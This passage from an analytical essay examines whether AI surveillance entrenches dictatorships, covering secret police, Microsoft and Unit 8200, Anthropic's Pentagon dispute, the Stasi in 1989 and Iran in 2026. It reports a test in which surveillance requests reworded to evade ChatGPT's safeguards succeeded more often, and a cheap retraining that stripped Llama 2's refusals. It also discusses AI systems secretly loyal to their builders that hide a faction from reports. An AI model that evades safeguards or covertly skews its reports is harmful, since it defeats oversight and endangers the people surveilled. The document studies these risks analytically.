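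Rulers may also prefer a weaker secret police than they could build. The political scientist Sheena Greitens explains why in *Dictators and Their Secret Police* (2016). A single agency that recruits from the whole population is good at finding popular opposition, but it is also well placed to overthrow the ruler. A ruler who is more afraid of a coup therefore divides the work among rival agencies and staffs them from a narrow, trusted group. These agencies know less about the population and tend to use more violence. The fear of a strong agency is reasonable. In October 1979, the head of South Korea's intelligence agency, Kim Jae-gyu, shot and killed President Park Chung-hee.

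AI could make it easier for a ruler to rely only on his own clan or region. He could staff a small agency with its members and still learn what the rest of the country was saying, because software would monitor their communications.

### Monitoring officials

Ordinary civil servants can obstruct a ruler too, by working slowly, leaking documents or losing files. In October 2026 the political scientist Maria Nagawa argued, in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, that they can do this because politicians cannot fully observe what officials want or do. AI is making officials easier to monitor. Governments collect more data on their staff, and software can merge records once kept in separate systems, so illiberal leaders can identify and punish large numbers of officials they consider disloyal. Nagawa draws on democracies as well as dictatorships and wants stronger legal protection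 for officials.

Officials can sometimes stop an automated system that monitors them. In 2019 the South China Morning Post described Zero Trust, a Chinese anti-corruption system that searched more than 150 government databases for suspicious transfers of land, property and money involving officials and their relatives. It had reportedly caught 8,721 government employees since 2012. But only 30 counties and cities, about 1 percent of the total, had tried it, and several had switched it off, apparently because it made officials uncomfortable.

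Corruption is easier to detect from records than disobedience, because a house bought with a bribe appears in the land register. Quiet resistance leaves less evidence, but an officer who closes twice as many cases as anyone else, or who opens a suspect's file the night before the suspect disappears, could attract attention. Leaders can also search for opinions directly. Reuters reported in April 2025 that political appointees had told managers at the US Environmental Protection Agency that Elon Musk's team was using AI to look for hostile remarks about Musk or President Trump in staff communications. The agency denied using AI to make personnel decisions.

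A government can also deal with uncooperative officials by automating the decisions left to their discretion. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) list such automation among the ways advanced AI could push a free society toward despotism. An official who has to approve every travel ban can quietly let one lapse, but if software issues the bans, the official may not hear about them until someone complains.

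### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Automation also gives some people outside the government a chance to refuse. A secret police that rents its storage and software needs engineers, cloud companies and model developers, who can withhold their services. Microsoft, for example, withdrew services from Unit 8200 in September 2025.

Microsoft said that it doesn't look at its customers' data. It began the investigation that led to the withdrawal after journalists, relying on leaks, revealed what the unit was storing. Some Microsoft employees had been protesting for months. The company fired several of them after a sit-in at its president's office in August 2025, and a month later it partly met their demands.

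The unit had time to prepare for the withdrawal. According to the Guardian, it moved up to 8,000 terabytes out of Microsoft's Dutch data center within days of the first article in August, and intelligence sources said it planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. But the withdrawal was still causing trouble in October 2026, when, according to The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK*, it was complicating an American prosecution. A man from Gaza accused of taking part in the attacks of October 7, 2023 had asked the court to halt the authentication of six recordings.

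*After the Storm over the IDF and 8200* (Edelson, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Microsoft announced stricter human rights checks on contracts with security agencies around the world and new channels for employees to report concerns. The channels may matter more than the original withdrawal, since employees are more likely than management to notice an odd contract. The changes didn't satisfy everyone. *Join the Workers' Intifada* (ynet, 2026) describes a Microsoft technician in Italy who resigned over the company's support for Unit 8200 and told colleagues that the people who build its technology have "the power and the responsibility".

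### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's contracts with the US Defense Department banned the use of its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the following dates from a court opinion. On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the new terms, and on February 26 it refused. On March 3 he declared Claude a supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

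The department said that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that it had no interest in it. It objected to a company setting limits on the military. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes an official who wrote that control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". This argument has some merit, because voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. But "any lawful use" protects people only as far as the law does. If Amodei is right that recording public conversations is probably constitutional, the old contract would have forbidden something the new one allowed.

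Two courts have reached opposite results in separate cases. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled for Anthropic, finding that the government had acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). On September 25 an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under a different law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it from doing authorized work, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was not meant for a contractor that openly enforces its restrictions.

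On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted that it would probably agree to rehear it, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*

The department has found other suppliers. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that in September it was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October. Anthropic's refusal therefore caused the department some months of disruption. It may also have helped a competitor obtain similar limits, since OpenAI said its own agreement with the department ruled out mass domestic surveillance. But the punishment could discourage other companies from refusing. Seventeen former officials who supported Anthropic's request for a rehearing warned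 that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors", as Vincent (2026) reports in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*.

### Models that refuse

A developer can also train the model itself to refuse. Anthropic has published a constitution describing how it wants Claude to behave. The company points out that people who seized power illegitimately have needed many others to cooperate, including soldiers, officials and ordinary employees, and that AI could make that cooperation unnecessary. It therefore asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that such a seizure requires, and to refuse to help, like a soldier who won't fire on peaceful protesters, even if the request comes from Anthropic.

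Writing down this aim doesn't guarantee the behavior, and other companies' models may have different aims. Hussain (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, tested how often OpenAI's chatbot refuses in practice by sending 110 requests to the free public version, without logging in, between March and May 2026. The requests covered seven kinds of work, including planning camera networks, profiling individuals and writing monitoring software. Half were plain requests, and the other half were worded to get around the model's safeguards.

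| Requests | Number | Answers with substantive help |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55 | 33 (60%) |
| Worded to get around safeguards | 55 | 40 (73%) |
| All | 110 | 73 (66%) |

ChatGPT helped most often with requests that combined several kinds of surveillance (11 of 12) and least often with disinformation and censorship (8 of 18). In a few cases it refused but then supplied code for a milder version of the request.

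These percentages describe this particular set of requests, which the researchers had revised after seeing how ChatGPT responded to early versions. One person judged all the answers, though ratings from two AI models mostly matched those judgments. Some requests, such as one for a system to recognize faces on many cameras, could have come from an airport. The researchers also didn't compare the answers with web search results, so the study can't show how much ChatGPT would have helped a secret police force.

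Giving advice is also different from doing the monitoring. A secret police would use a model mainly to read transcripts, and a request to summarize a phone call and list any complaints could just as well come from a customer service department. A model that receives one call at a time may have no information showing that the state is recording everybody, whereas a soldier ordered to fire on a crowd knows what the order means. If the model refused every request that might be part of surveillance, it would be useless to many honest customers.

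Copies of a model also tend to behave alike. Given the same instructions, a thousand copies will mostly all help or all refuse, whereas a few in a thousand human officers may have scruples that the rest lack. A model that reliably refused could therefore be a stronger check than human conscience, because it would stop the whole operation at once. But if its refusals were unreliable, it could be a much weaker check, since an agency that found a wording the model accepted could use it for every request.

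### Models nobody can withdraw

Open-weight models weaken both kinds of refusal, the developer's and the model's. Once a government has copied the files to its own computers, the developer can't cut it off and may never learn what it is doing. The government can also retrain the model to refuse less. In 2023, Simon Lermen and colleagues spent less than $200 retraining the largest chat version of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, after which it refused only about 1 percent of harmful requests. Developers have since looked for safeguards that are harder to remove, but a government can spend far more than $200 on removing them.

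The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones, which matters little for sorting phone calls. A government that used open-weight models would still depend on chip sellers. But a country of East Germany's size might need only about 1,600 chips, as estimated earlier, and if one seller refused to supply them, the government might get them from rival companies, smugglers or secondhand dealers.

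A state that runs the whole surveillance system itself no longer depends on a supplier such as Microsoft or Amazon, which might refuse to cooperate. But it has to employ the engineers who would otherwise work for those companies, and they might refuse too.

### The people who remain

Those engineers could have a good deal of bargaining power. In 2013, the political scientist Milan Svolik showed with a mathematical model that a ruler who depends on soldiers to suppress mass opposition has to give them resources and influence, which they can then use against the ruler. The administrators of a national monitoring system could make similar demands if nobody else understood how it worked. But their position is probably weaker than a general's, because much of the software is standard and AI can increasingly maintain it, so a ruler could replace them more easily.

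The greater danger to the ruler is that someone who controls the system will use it against him. An archive of everyone's calls includes those of ministers, generals and the ruler's family. J. Edgar Hoover, who directed the FBI and its predecessor from 1924 until his death in 1972, kept files on the private lives of politicians, and presidents who disliked him left him in office. His agents had to gather that material case by case, whereas the administrator of an automated archive could retrieve similar material with a one-sentence request.

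The people who train a model could also make it favor them. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn that AI systems might be secretly loyal to whoever built them. Such a model could leave one faction's conversations out of its reports, and a ruler who read only the reports would not notice. Katsas accepted a milder version of this worry in his ruling on Claude.

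A ruler can respond as Greitens describes, by giving rival agencies separate systems and having them watch each other. But then no agency has a complete file on anyone, so the ruler loses some of the benefit of automation. The ruler also needs more people, which brings back some of the risk of leaks.

Automation has advanced most in listening, where people's refusal to do the work seldom stopped a ruler, and much less in arrests and crowd control, where refusals have sometimes been decisive. Software can restrict people's movements, as the red health codes did, but it can't yet search a house or clear a square. Semi-autonomous police robots are at an early stage, according to Lawfare, though their use is likely to grow as they become cheaper. Until robots can do this work, a ruler who can identify everyone in a crowd still has to order other people to remove them.

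## Whether cheaper monitoring keeps a regime in power

A ruler can weigh monitoring like any other purchase. It pays when

Δp × V > C

where Δp is the fall in the ruler's chance of losing power each year, V is the value the ruler puts on keeping it, and C is the full annual cost. That cost includes any anger or economic damage the monitoring causes, as well as staff and software. Automation lowers C. But entrenchment depends on Δp, which may hardly change.

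Suppose that losing power would cost a ruler $100 billion, and that without monitoring the chance of losing it is 5 percent a year. Suppose also that a secret police the size of the Stasi, at the $1.8 billion a year estimated earlier, cuts that chance to 3 percent. The reduction is worth $2 billion a year, so the ruler gains $200 million a year after paying for the police. Now suppose that software does the same work slightly better for a tenth of the price.

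| | Annual cost | Chance of losing power each year | Chance of lasting 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | none | 5% | 36% |
| Human secret police | $1.8 billion | 3% | 54% |
| Software, slightly better | $180 million | 2.9% | 56% |
| Software, much better | $180 million | 1% | 82% |

In the third row, the ruler saves more than $1.6 billion a year but is hardly any safer. People who fear that AI will entrench dictatorships are imagining something like the fourth row, where software stops threats that human officers missed.

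A lower price alone matters more to a ruler with less to protect. If power is worth only $20 billion, a human secret police costs $1.8 billion a year and saves $400 million, so the ruler goes without. Software at $180 million is worth buying, and it raises the chance of lasting 20 years from 36 to 56 percent. Cheap monitoring could therefore help governments that never had a secret police like the Stasi more than those that did.

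### How dictators lose power

Milan Svolik divides a dictator's difficulties into the problem of authoritarian control, which comes from the people the dictator rules, and the problem of power-sharing, which comes from the allies the dictator rules with. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (Karpa, Klarl and Rochlitz, 2021) summarizes the two dangers as revolution from below and palace coups from within. In his 2012 book *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, Svolik classified how 303 authoritarian leaders lost power by irregular means between 1946 and 2008.

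| How the leader lost power | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coup | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratize | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

A coup may need only a few dozen officers and ministers, and even a poor government could always afford to tap their phones. The shortage of people to do the monitoring protected ordinary people much more than generals, so ending it helps a regime least against coups, which were the most common threat. Software may still help a ruler who suspects that the people monitoring a general are loyal to that general.

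Coups have become rarer. Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright reported in 2020 that coups brought down about 9 percent of the dictatorships that fell between 2001 and 2017, and that mass movements brought down about twice as many. Monitoring the whole population guards most directly against revolt. They also found that dictatorships using more digital repression faced fewer protests, but this is a correlation, and stable governments may have more money for software.

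When an old ruler dies, monitoring can help the ruling group watch rival heirs, but most regimes already survive a ruler's death in office. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that the regime continued in 92 percent of 79 cases in which a dictator died in office between 1946 and 2014.

Economic failure is harder to prevent through surveillance. Leaders may learn sooner that shops are empty, but they still have to fill them. Domestic monitoring also does little to stop a stronger foreign army. Invasions toppled Nazi Germany, the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia and Saddam Hussein in Iraq, and a better secret police would probably not have saved any of them.

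### Stopping protest before it starts

New technology helps protesters as well as police. *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights* (Dragu and Lupu, 2020) presents a mathematical model of a government and an opposition group. The government chooses how much effort to put into preventive repression, meaning surveillance and other measures that stop opponents from organizing. The opposition group chooses how hard to organize. In the model, technology makes both repression and organizing easier.

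The harder the opposition works, the more the government gains from repression. But the harder the government represses, the less the opposition gains from organizing, because its efforts are more likely to fail. It follows that better technology leads to more repression. If it led to less, organizing would be both easier and safer, so the opposition would do more of it. But a government with better tools and a more active opposition would repress more, which contradicts the assumption.

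Dragu and Lupu also find that technology makes a government more likely to stop the opposition before it can mobilize. That doesn't necessarily make the government more likely to survive. Suppose the police used to stop 60 percent of movements early, and 20 percent of the rest brought the government down. Each movement had an 8 percent chance of success. If the police now stop 70 percent, but phones help the remaining movements grow so fast that 30 percent of them succeed, the chance rises to 9 percent.

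In the model, a government always gains from technology that leads the opposition to organize less. Governments that can allow some technologies and ban others are therefore more likely to entrench themselves. Automated listening may be especially useful to them because only the state has access to everyone's phone calls, although protesters can use language models for other tasks, such as writing leaflets.

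The model treats the government as a single actor, but a ruler needs other people to carry out repression. In a 2019 model by Dragu and Adam Przeworski, security agents can bargain for a larger share of the ruler's gains, as soldiers can in Svolik's model. So preventing revolts can make the problem of power-sharing worse.

### From welfare to arrests

China built its police technology at different times in different places. In *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, Xu (2020) compared these places to study how surveillance changes the way a government deals with discontent. A dictator can arrest opponents, which works best when the police know who the committed ones are. If they don't, the dictator can try to co-opt moderate critics by spending money on services that benefit everyone, so that they have less reason to join the radicals. Xu therefore expected better surveillance to bring more arrests and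 less spending on such services.

Xu studied the Golden Shield Project, a national police system whose first phase connected population databases to identity scanners in places such as hotels, internet cafés and stations. If a known petitioner booked a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop the journey. Xu compared how much an outcome changed in places that had completed the system with how much it changed elsewhere over the same period, a method called difference-in-differences.

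Counties that had the first phase by 2005 later spent 3.6 to 11.6 percent more on public security than other counties, depending on the statistical method. Their spending on welfare and agriculture grew more slowly. The second phase added street cameras. Counties in the camera pilot program had about 0.1 more recorded political prisoners a year than other counties. The average was 0.13, so this nearly doubled the number, but across the roughly 660 pilot counties that is little more than 60 extra prisoners a year.

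The evidence on cameras is stronger than Xu's. Xu inferred which places had completed the first phase from about 40 awards that the police ministry gave for good work on it, but police forces that win awards may have been growing anyway. Past political arrests did not predict which counties joined the camera pilot program, and before it began, the number of prisoners had followed almost the same trend in the counties that joined as in those that didn't.

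By 2017 the difference in prisoners had disappeared. Xu suggests that the police may have already arrested most dissidents, or that dissidents had learned to hide, but could not tell from the data which was true. The first explanation would suggest that the regime was more secure, because it had removed its opponents. The second would suggest that it was less secure, because it could no longer find them and had already slowed the growth of the services that kept moderates content.

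### Face recognition and unrest

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) came closer to measuring whether surveillance makes a government safer. Their paper shares the title *AI-tocracy* with the study of censorship software described earlier. They combined records of local unrest in China with police contracts for face recognition software. Police bought more of the software after unrest, so the places with the most of it were often the most restless. Simply comparing places could therefore have made the software look useless even if it worked.

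The economists avoided this problem by using the weather. A thunderstorm can keep would-be protesters at home, and the police can't control it. The researchers chose the best predictors of unrest from 18 weather measures and their combinations, taking account of whether protests were happening elsewhere in China that day. They then checked whether weather that favored protest led to less unrest where the police had already bought more face recognition.

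An increase of one standard deviation in the police's stock of face recognition reduced the effect of protest-friendly weather on unrest by about a quarter, and by at least half where the police had also bought high-resolution cameras. Cameras alone did not suppress unrest, and neither did AI that other government departments had bought. The estimate of a quarter is fairly uncertain because it is statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level with some sets of controls but only at the looser 10 percent level with others.

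Police departments also hired fewer people in the year after buying the software, and more of the new recruits went into desk jobs instead of patrols. This is better evidence than China's national staff totals that machines replace police labor. But it covers only new hires, so it doesn't show that departments dismissed existing officers.

Most local unrest in China never threatens the central government. The political scientist Peter Lorentzen has argued that small protests help Beijing by revealing which local officials are making people angry. A government that faces fewer protests may therefore be safer, or it may have lost a warning about its officials. Beraja and colleagues write that they do not believe China owes its political stability mainly to AI.

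The effect could also fade. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?*, argue that monitoring makes people in China follow everyday rules more closely at first, but they get used to it and revise their estimate of the risk. *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (Population Studies and Training Center, 2026) describes a different limit, proposed by the researcher Han Zhang. Information doesn't prevent a protest unless local police and grid workers act on it, and governments used to have little idea whether they were actually patrolling. Zhang's "two-layer panopticon" therefore monitors these agents as well as citizens.

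### Economic damage

Monitoring can weaken a regime if it makes the country poorer. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) measures the damage that Stasi informants left behind by comparing neighboring counties on either side of a district border after reunification. The Stasi's district offices had their own recruitment strategies, so these counties could be similar in other ways but have very different numbers of informants.

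Where informants per head were one standard deviation higher, people's trust in strangers was 0.1 standard deviations lower, they earned 84 euros a month less, and they had spent 1.4 percentage points more of their time unemployed. They were also less likely to be self-employed. The published version, *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (2021), also reports lower trust and worse economic results.

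These losses came after the regime had gone, in a market economy where people need trust to start a business or hire a stranger. They don't measure how much informants had held back East Germany's planned economy. Software might do less of this damage, because it doesn't make people suspect their friends. If so, replacing informants with software would reduce the harm to the economy as well as save the ruler the informants' pay.

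Surveillance contracts can help one part of the economy. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese firms produced about 49 percent more software in the two years after their first police contract in a place with recent unrest. Those firms also became three times as likely to start exporting.

### Why revolts come as a surprise

The economist Timur Kuran used preference falsification to explain why revolutions surprise even the people who join them. When people hide their real views out of fear, each sees others who appear loyal and concludes that protesting would be hopeless. The government therefore looks stable to both its opponents and its own leaders.

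Suppose ten workers all dislike the government. One will protest alone. Two will join once they see two people protesting, and the other seven will join once they see three, four, five, six, seven, eight and nine people respectively. The first worker goes out, nobody follows, and the government looks secure. Now suppose one of the two waiting for two protesters becomes slightly angrier and needs to see only one. That worker joins the first, a third joins them, and soon all ten are on the street, although private opinion has hardly changed.

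With software that reads people's messages, the government could learn that all ten workers dislike it. Predicting the protest would be much harder, because the worker who set it off may not have known how many people it would take. But the police could prevent the protest without predicting the whole chain, because nobody else moves if they arrest the worker who was willing to protest alone. The radicals in Xu's theory are people like this worker, and finding them is the most plausible way for better monitoring to make a revolt less likely.

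The ruler can't be sure this will work, because new people can become angry enough to be the first to act. Monitoring that everyone knows about also encourages preference falsification. Anastasopoulos and Lian think the resulting calm is fragile. Many people obey because they believe the system sees everything, and once they see it fail, their fear can quickly turn into anger.

### East Germany in 1989

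The Stasi had spent decades preparing for a repeat of the 1953 uprising. It sent the leadership secret reports on shortages, emigration and the public mood. But in 1957 the party leader, Walter Ulbricht, complained that the mood reports spread enemy propaganda by legal means, and the Stasi cut them back for several years.

On November 13, 1989, Erich Mielke told parliament that his ministry had reported how many doctors and teachers were leaving the country, but that much of what it reported "was not always taken into account". According to Münkel, Mielke was astonished that Erich Honecker and the rest of the Politburo had largely ignored the reports.

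Mielke had an obvious interest in blaming others. Popplewell (1992), in *The Stasi and the East German Revolution of 1989*, argues that the Stasi gave the leaders a distorted picture and so encouraged them to resist reform. Its officers shared the party's ideology, and even during the revolution they believed that presenting party policy more vigorously could win people back. The reports also lost detail on the way up. A former analyst at headquarters recalled that county offices compiled them and district offices condensed them, so he and his colleagues did not receive the original information.

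Both accounts can be true. The Stasi knew that people were unhappy but misjudged what they might do about it. It regarded the civil rights groups as marginal and thought it had them under control. In a June 1989 report, the Stasi counted about 2,500 active members in some 160 groups. They were too few to bring down a government, and the Stasi had informants in many of the groups.

The crisis began during the summer, when thousands of East Germans left for Hungary, which was opening its border with Austria. At a meeting on August 31, Mielke asked his generals whether another June 17, the date of the 1953 uprising, was about to break out. A colonel assured him it was not. In September opponents founded New Forum and other organizations, and the protests grew from hundreds of people to thousands.

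Honecker wanted the security forces to suppress the demonstrations. Police in Dresden used water cannon on October 4, 1989, and on October 7, East Germany's 40th anniversary, police and Stasi officers beat and arrested demonstrators in Berlin. The Stasi worried that too much violence would lead factory workers to join the protests, as they had in 1953.

On October 9 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig. The authorities had assembled thousands of police, soldiers and factory militia members, and hospitals had prepared for casualties. Three local party officials joined the conductor Kurt Masur in a public appeal for calm. Faced with such a large crowd, the local commanders held their forces back, and nobody fired. People across the country could now see how many others were willing to protest, and that the state had let them.

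Mielke supported Honecker's removal on October 17. The new leader, Egon Krenz, tried to keep the party in power without open violence, and the Stasi sent its informants to steer the opposition groups away from more radical demands. When that failed, senior officials in the Stasi, the interior ministry and the party's security department considered a state of emergency, but the Politburo refused to discuss it.

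The opening of the Berlin Wall on November 9 surprised most Stasi officers as much as anyone else. By then the ministry had started moving files out of its county offices because it feared that protesters would storm them. It went on to destroy many files and break off contact with most of its local offices' informants, and so lost much of its ability to gather information. On December 4 and 5, citizens occupied Stasi offices around the country, and the officers inside did not resist by force.

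The Soviet Union mattered at least as much as any of this. Its tanks had crushed the East German uprising of 1953. In 1989 it had more than 300,000 soldiers in the country, but Mikhail Gorbachev kept them in their barracks. East Germany's leaders had always relied on that army, and they now had to decide whether to shoot protesters without its support.

Language models might have given Honecker a more accurate account of the public mood, because Stasi headquarters could have searched the original conversations, but they would not have made him believe it. The Stasi also had little left to discover about the protests in Leipzig, which followed prayers at the same church every Monday. Earlier monitoring might have identified more of the people who were ready to protest first, but by October thousands of people with no history of opposition were marching.

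China's leaders had faced a similar decision a few months before. Their security services had not prevented enormous protests in Beijing, but in June 1989 the army obeyed orders to clear the city and killed hundreds of people, possibly thousands. The Chinese government survived with a much weaker surveillance system than East Germany's. The two countries differed in many ways, so comparing them can't isolate one cause, but willingness to shoot protesters explains more of why their fates differed than the quality of monitoring.

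### Iran in 2026

After the protests of 2022, which began when a young woman died in the custody of the morality police, Iran's government used AI-driven street cameras to detect women who broke the dress code by leaving their hair uncovered. The technology suits this task because uncovered hair is visible and the government already has photographs of its citizens. But many women continued to appear in public with uncovered hair. Even when the government identified them, it had too few officers to punish them all and was unwilling to accept the anger that would follow.

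In January 2026 people protested in all 31 of Iran's provinces. Anastasopoulos and Lian say that millions took part and that the protests were the largest since the 1979 revolution. The cameras had not prevented them. The government survived by using live ammunition and bringing in foreign Shia militias. Estimates of the death toll vary widely, but Anastasopoulos and Lian write that it may have exceeded 30,000.

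Foreign militias may have helped Iran's government because their fighters have fewer ties to the people they shoot at. In Leipzig, many of the police and militiamen came from the region, and some could expect to see neighbors in the crowd. Iran's government had people who would kill for it, and cheaper monitoring would not have provided them. Monitoring may have helped in other ways, such as by identifying protesters afterward.

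Governments also tend to lose information during a revolt. Iran has repeatedly cut off the internet during protests since 2019, which stops people from coordinating but also deprives its security services of the messages and online activity they monitor.

East Germany and Iran alone are a misleading test of monitoring, because both are famous for the failure of prevention. When police quietly arrest an organizer and no protest follows, historians have no protest to record. Dragu and Lupu make a related point about human rights. If police shoot fewer protesters, the reason may be that governments have become better at preventing protests. The Chinese weather study is valuable because it estimates how much unrest was prevented.

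### The case for permanent rule

In "The Totalitarian Threat" (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan examined the strongest claim about entrenchment, that a totalitarian government could last forever. He argued that ordinary people rarely overthrow totalitarian regimes. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany. The Soviet Union and China stopped being totalitarian because Stalin and Mao died and later leaders were less committed to the system. This fits the finding that regimes usually survive a dictator's death, since the same party can stay in power and rule very differently.

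Caplan concluded that succession was the main weakness of totalitarian regimes. Technology might remove it by extending a ruler's life, or by letting the ruling group screen future leaders for loyalty. He thought foreign rivals were a second weakness. As long as freer and richer countries exist, citizens can compare their lives with those abroad, and leaders notice that their own country is falling behind.

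Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman made a more general argument in "AGI and Lock-in" (2022). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work that people can do. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A ruler or group could record its goals in great detail, perhaps in the form of an AI system that understands them.
2. Computers can copy digital information exactly and correct errors in it, so the goals need not change when people die.
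3. AI systems that share those goals could run the government, the economy and the armed forces. If one began to drift, the others could replace it with an earlier copy.
4. If no outside power could defeat this government, it could pursue the same goals for millions of years or longer.

Finnveden and colleagues argue that this would be technically possible, not that it is likely. Their argument also applies to good institutions, such as one that a large majority of the world's powers set up to keep the peace.

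Language models that read phone calls provide only monitoring, which is a small part of what a regime needs to rule permanently. The regime also needs AI that enforces the ruler's orders, since human soldiers may refuse, and either a successor who can't change course or no successor at all. It must also face no rival that could win a war against it or offer a visibly better life.

The argument's premises are probably not independent, which weakens the objection that they are unlikely to all hold at once. If three independent premises each had a 50 percent chance, all of them would hold only 12.5 percent of the time. But AI good enough to replace soldiers could probably replace workers and officials too, and it could carry out a dead ruler's wishes. A single technical advance might therefore make most of the premises true.

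A harder problem for the argument is that a permanent regime needs a very low risk of failure. A regime with a one-in-a-thousand chance of falling each year would be far more stable than any modern dictatorship, yet it would have a 37 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years and about one chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000. Finnveden and colleagues can answer that many copies checking each other would keep the risk much lower. That works against random errors, but if every copy has the same flaw, none of them may notice it. The flaw could be a secret loyalty to whoever built the systems.

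The ruler would also have to trust the AI before handing over control, and developers can't yet guarantee that an AI system will keep the goals they meant to give it. A cautious dictator might prefer soldiers who sometimes refuse orders to machines that could all turn against him at once, but one who is about to lose power anyway has less reason to be cautious.

But a regime can do enormous harm without lasting forever. If automation reduced a government's yearly risk of falling from 5 to 1 percent, as in the last row of the first table, its expected life would rise from 20 years to 100. Nearly half of the people born under it would die before it ended. Reducing the risk that far would take much less than AGI but more than cheap monitoring, because a government that can hear everyone may still fall to a coup, bankruptcy or an army's refusal to fire.

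The absence of foreign rivals may be the hardest premise to satisfy. Caplan estimated a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand. His estimate fell to 0.1 percent if the world stayed divided into as many countries as it has now, and rose to 25 percent if it came under a single government. He acknowledged that these are guesses, but they depend far more on the number of governments than on how well any of them can watch its citizens. Cheap monitoring doesn't reduce that number, since a dictator's rivals can buy the same software.
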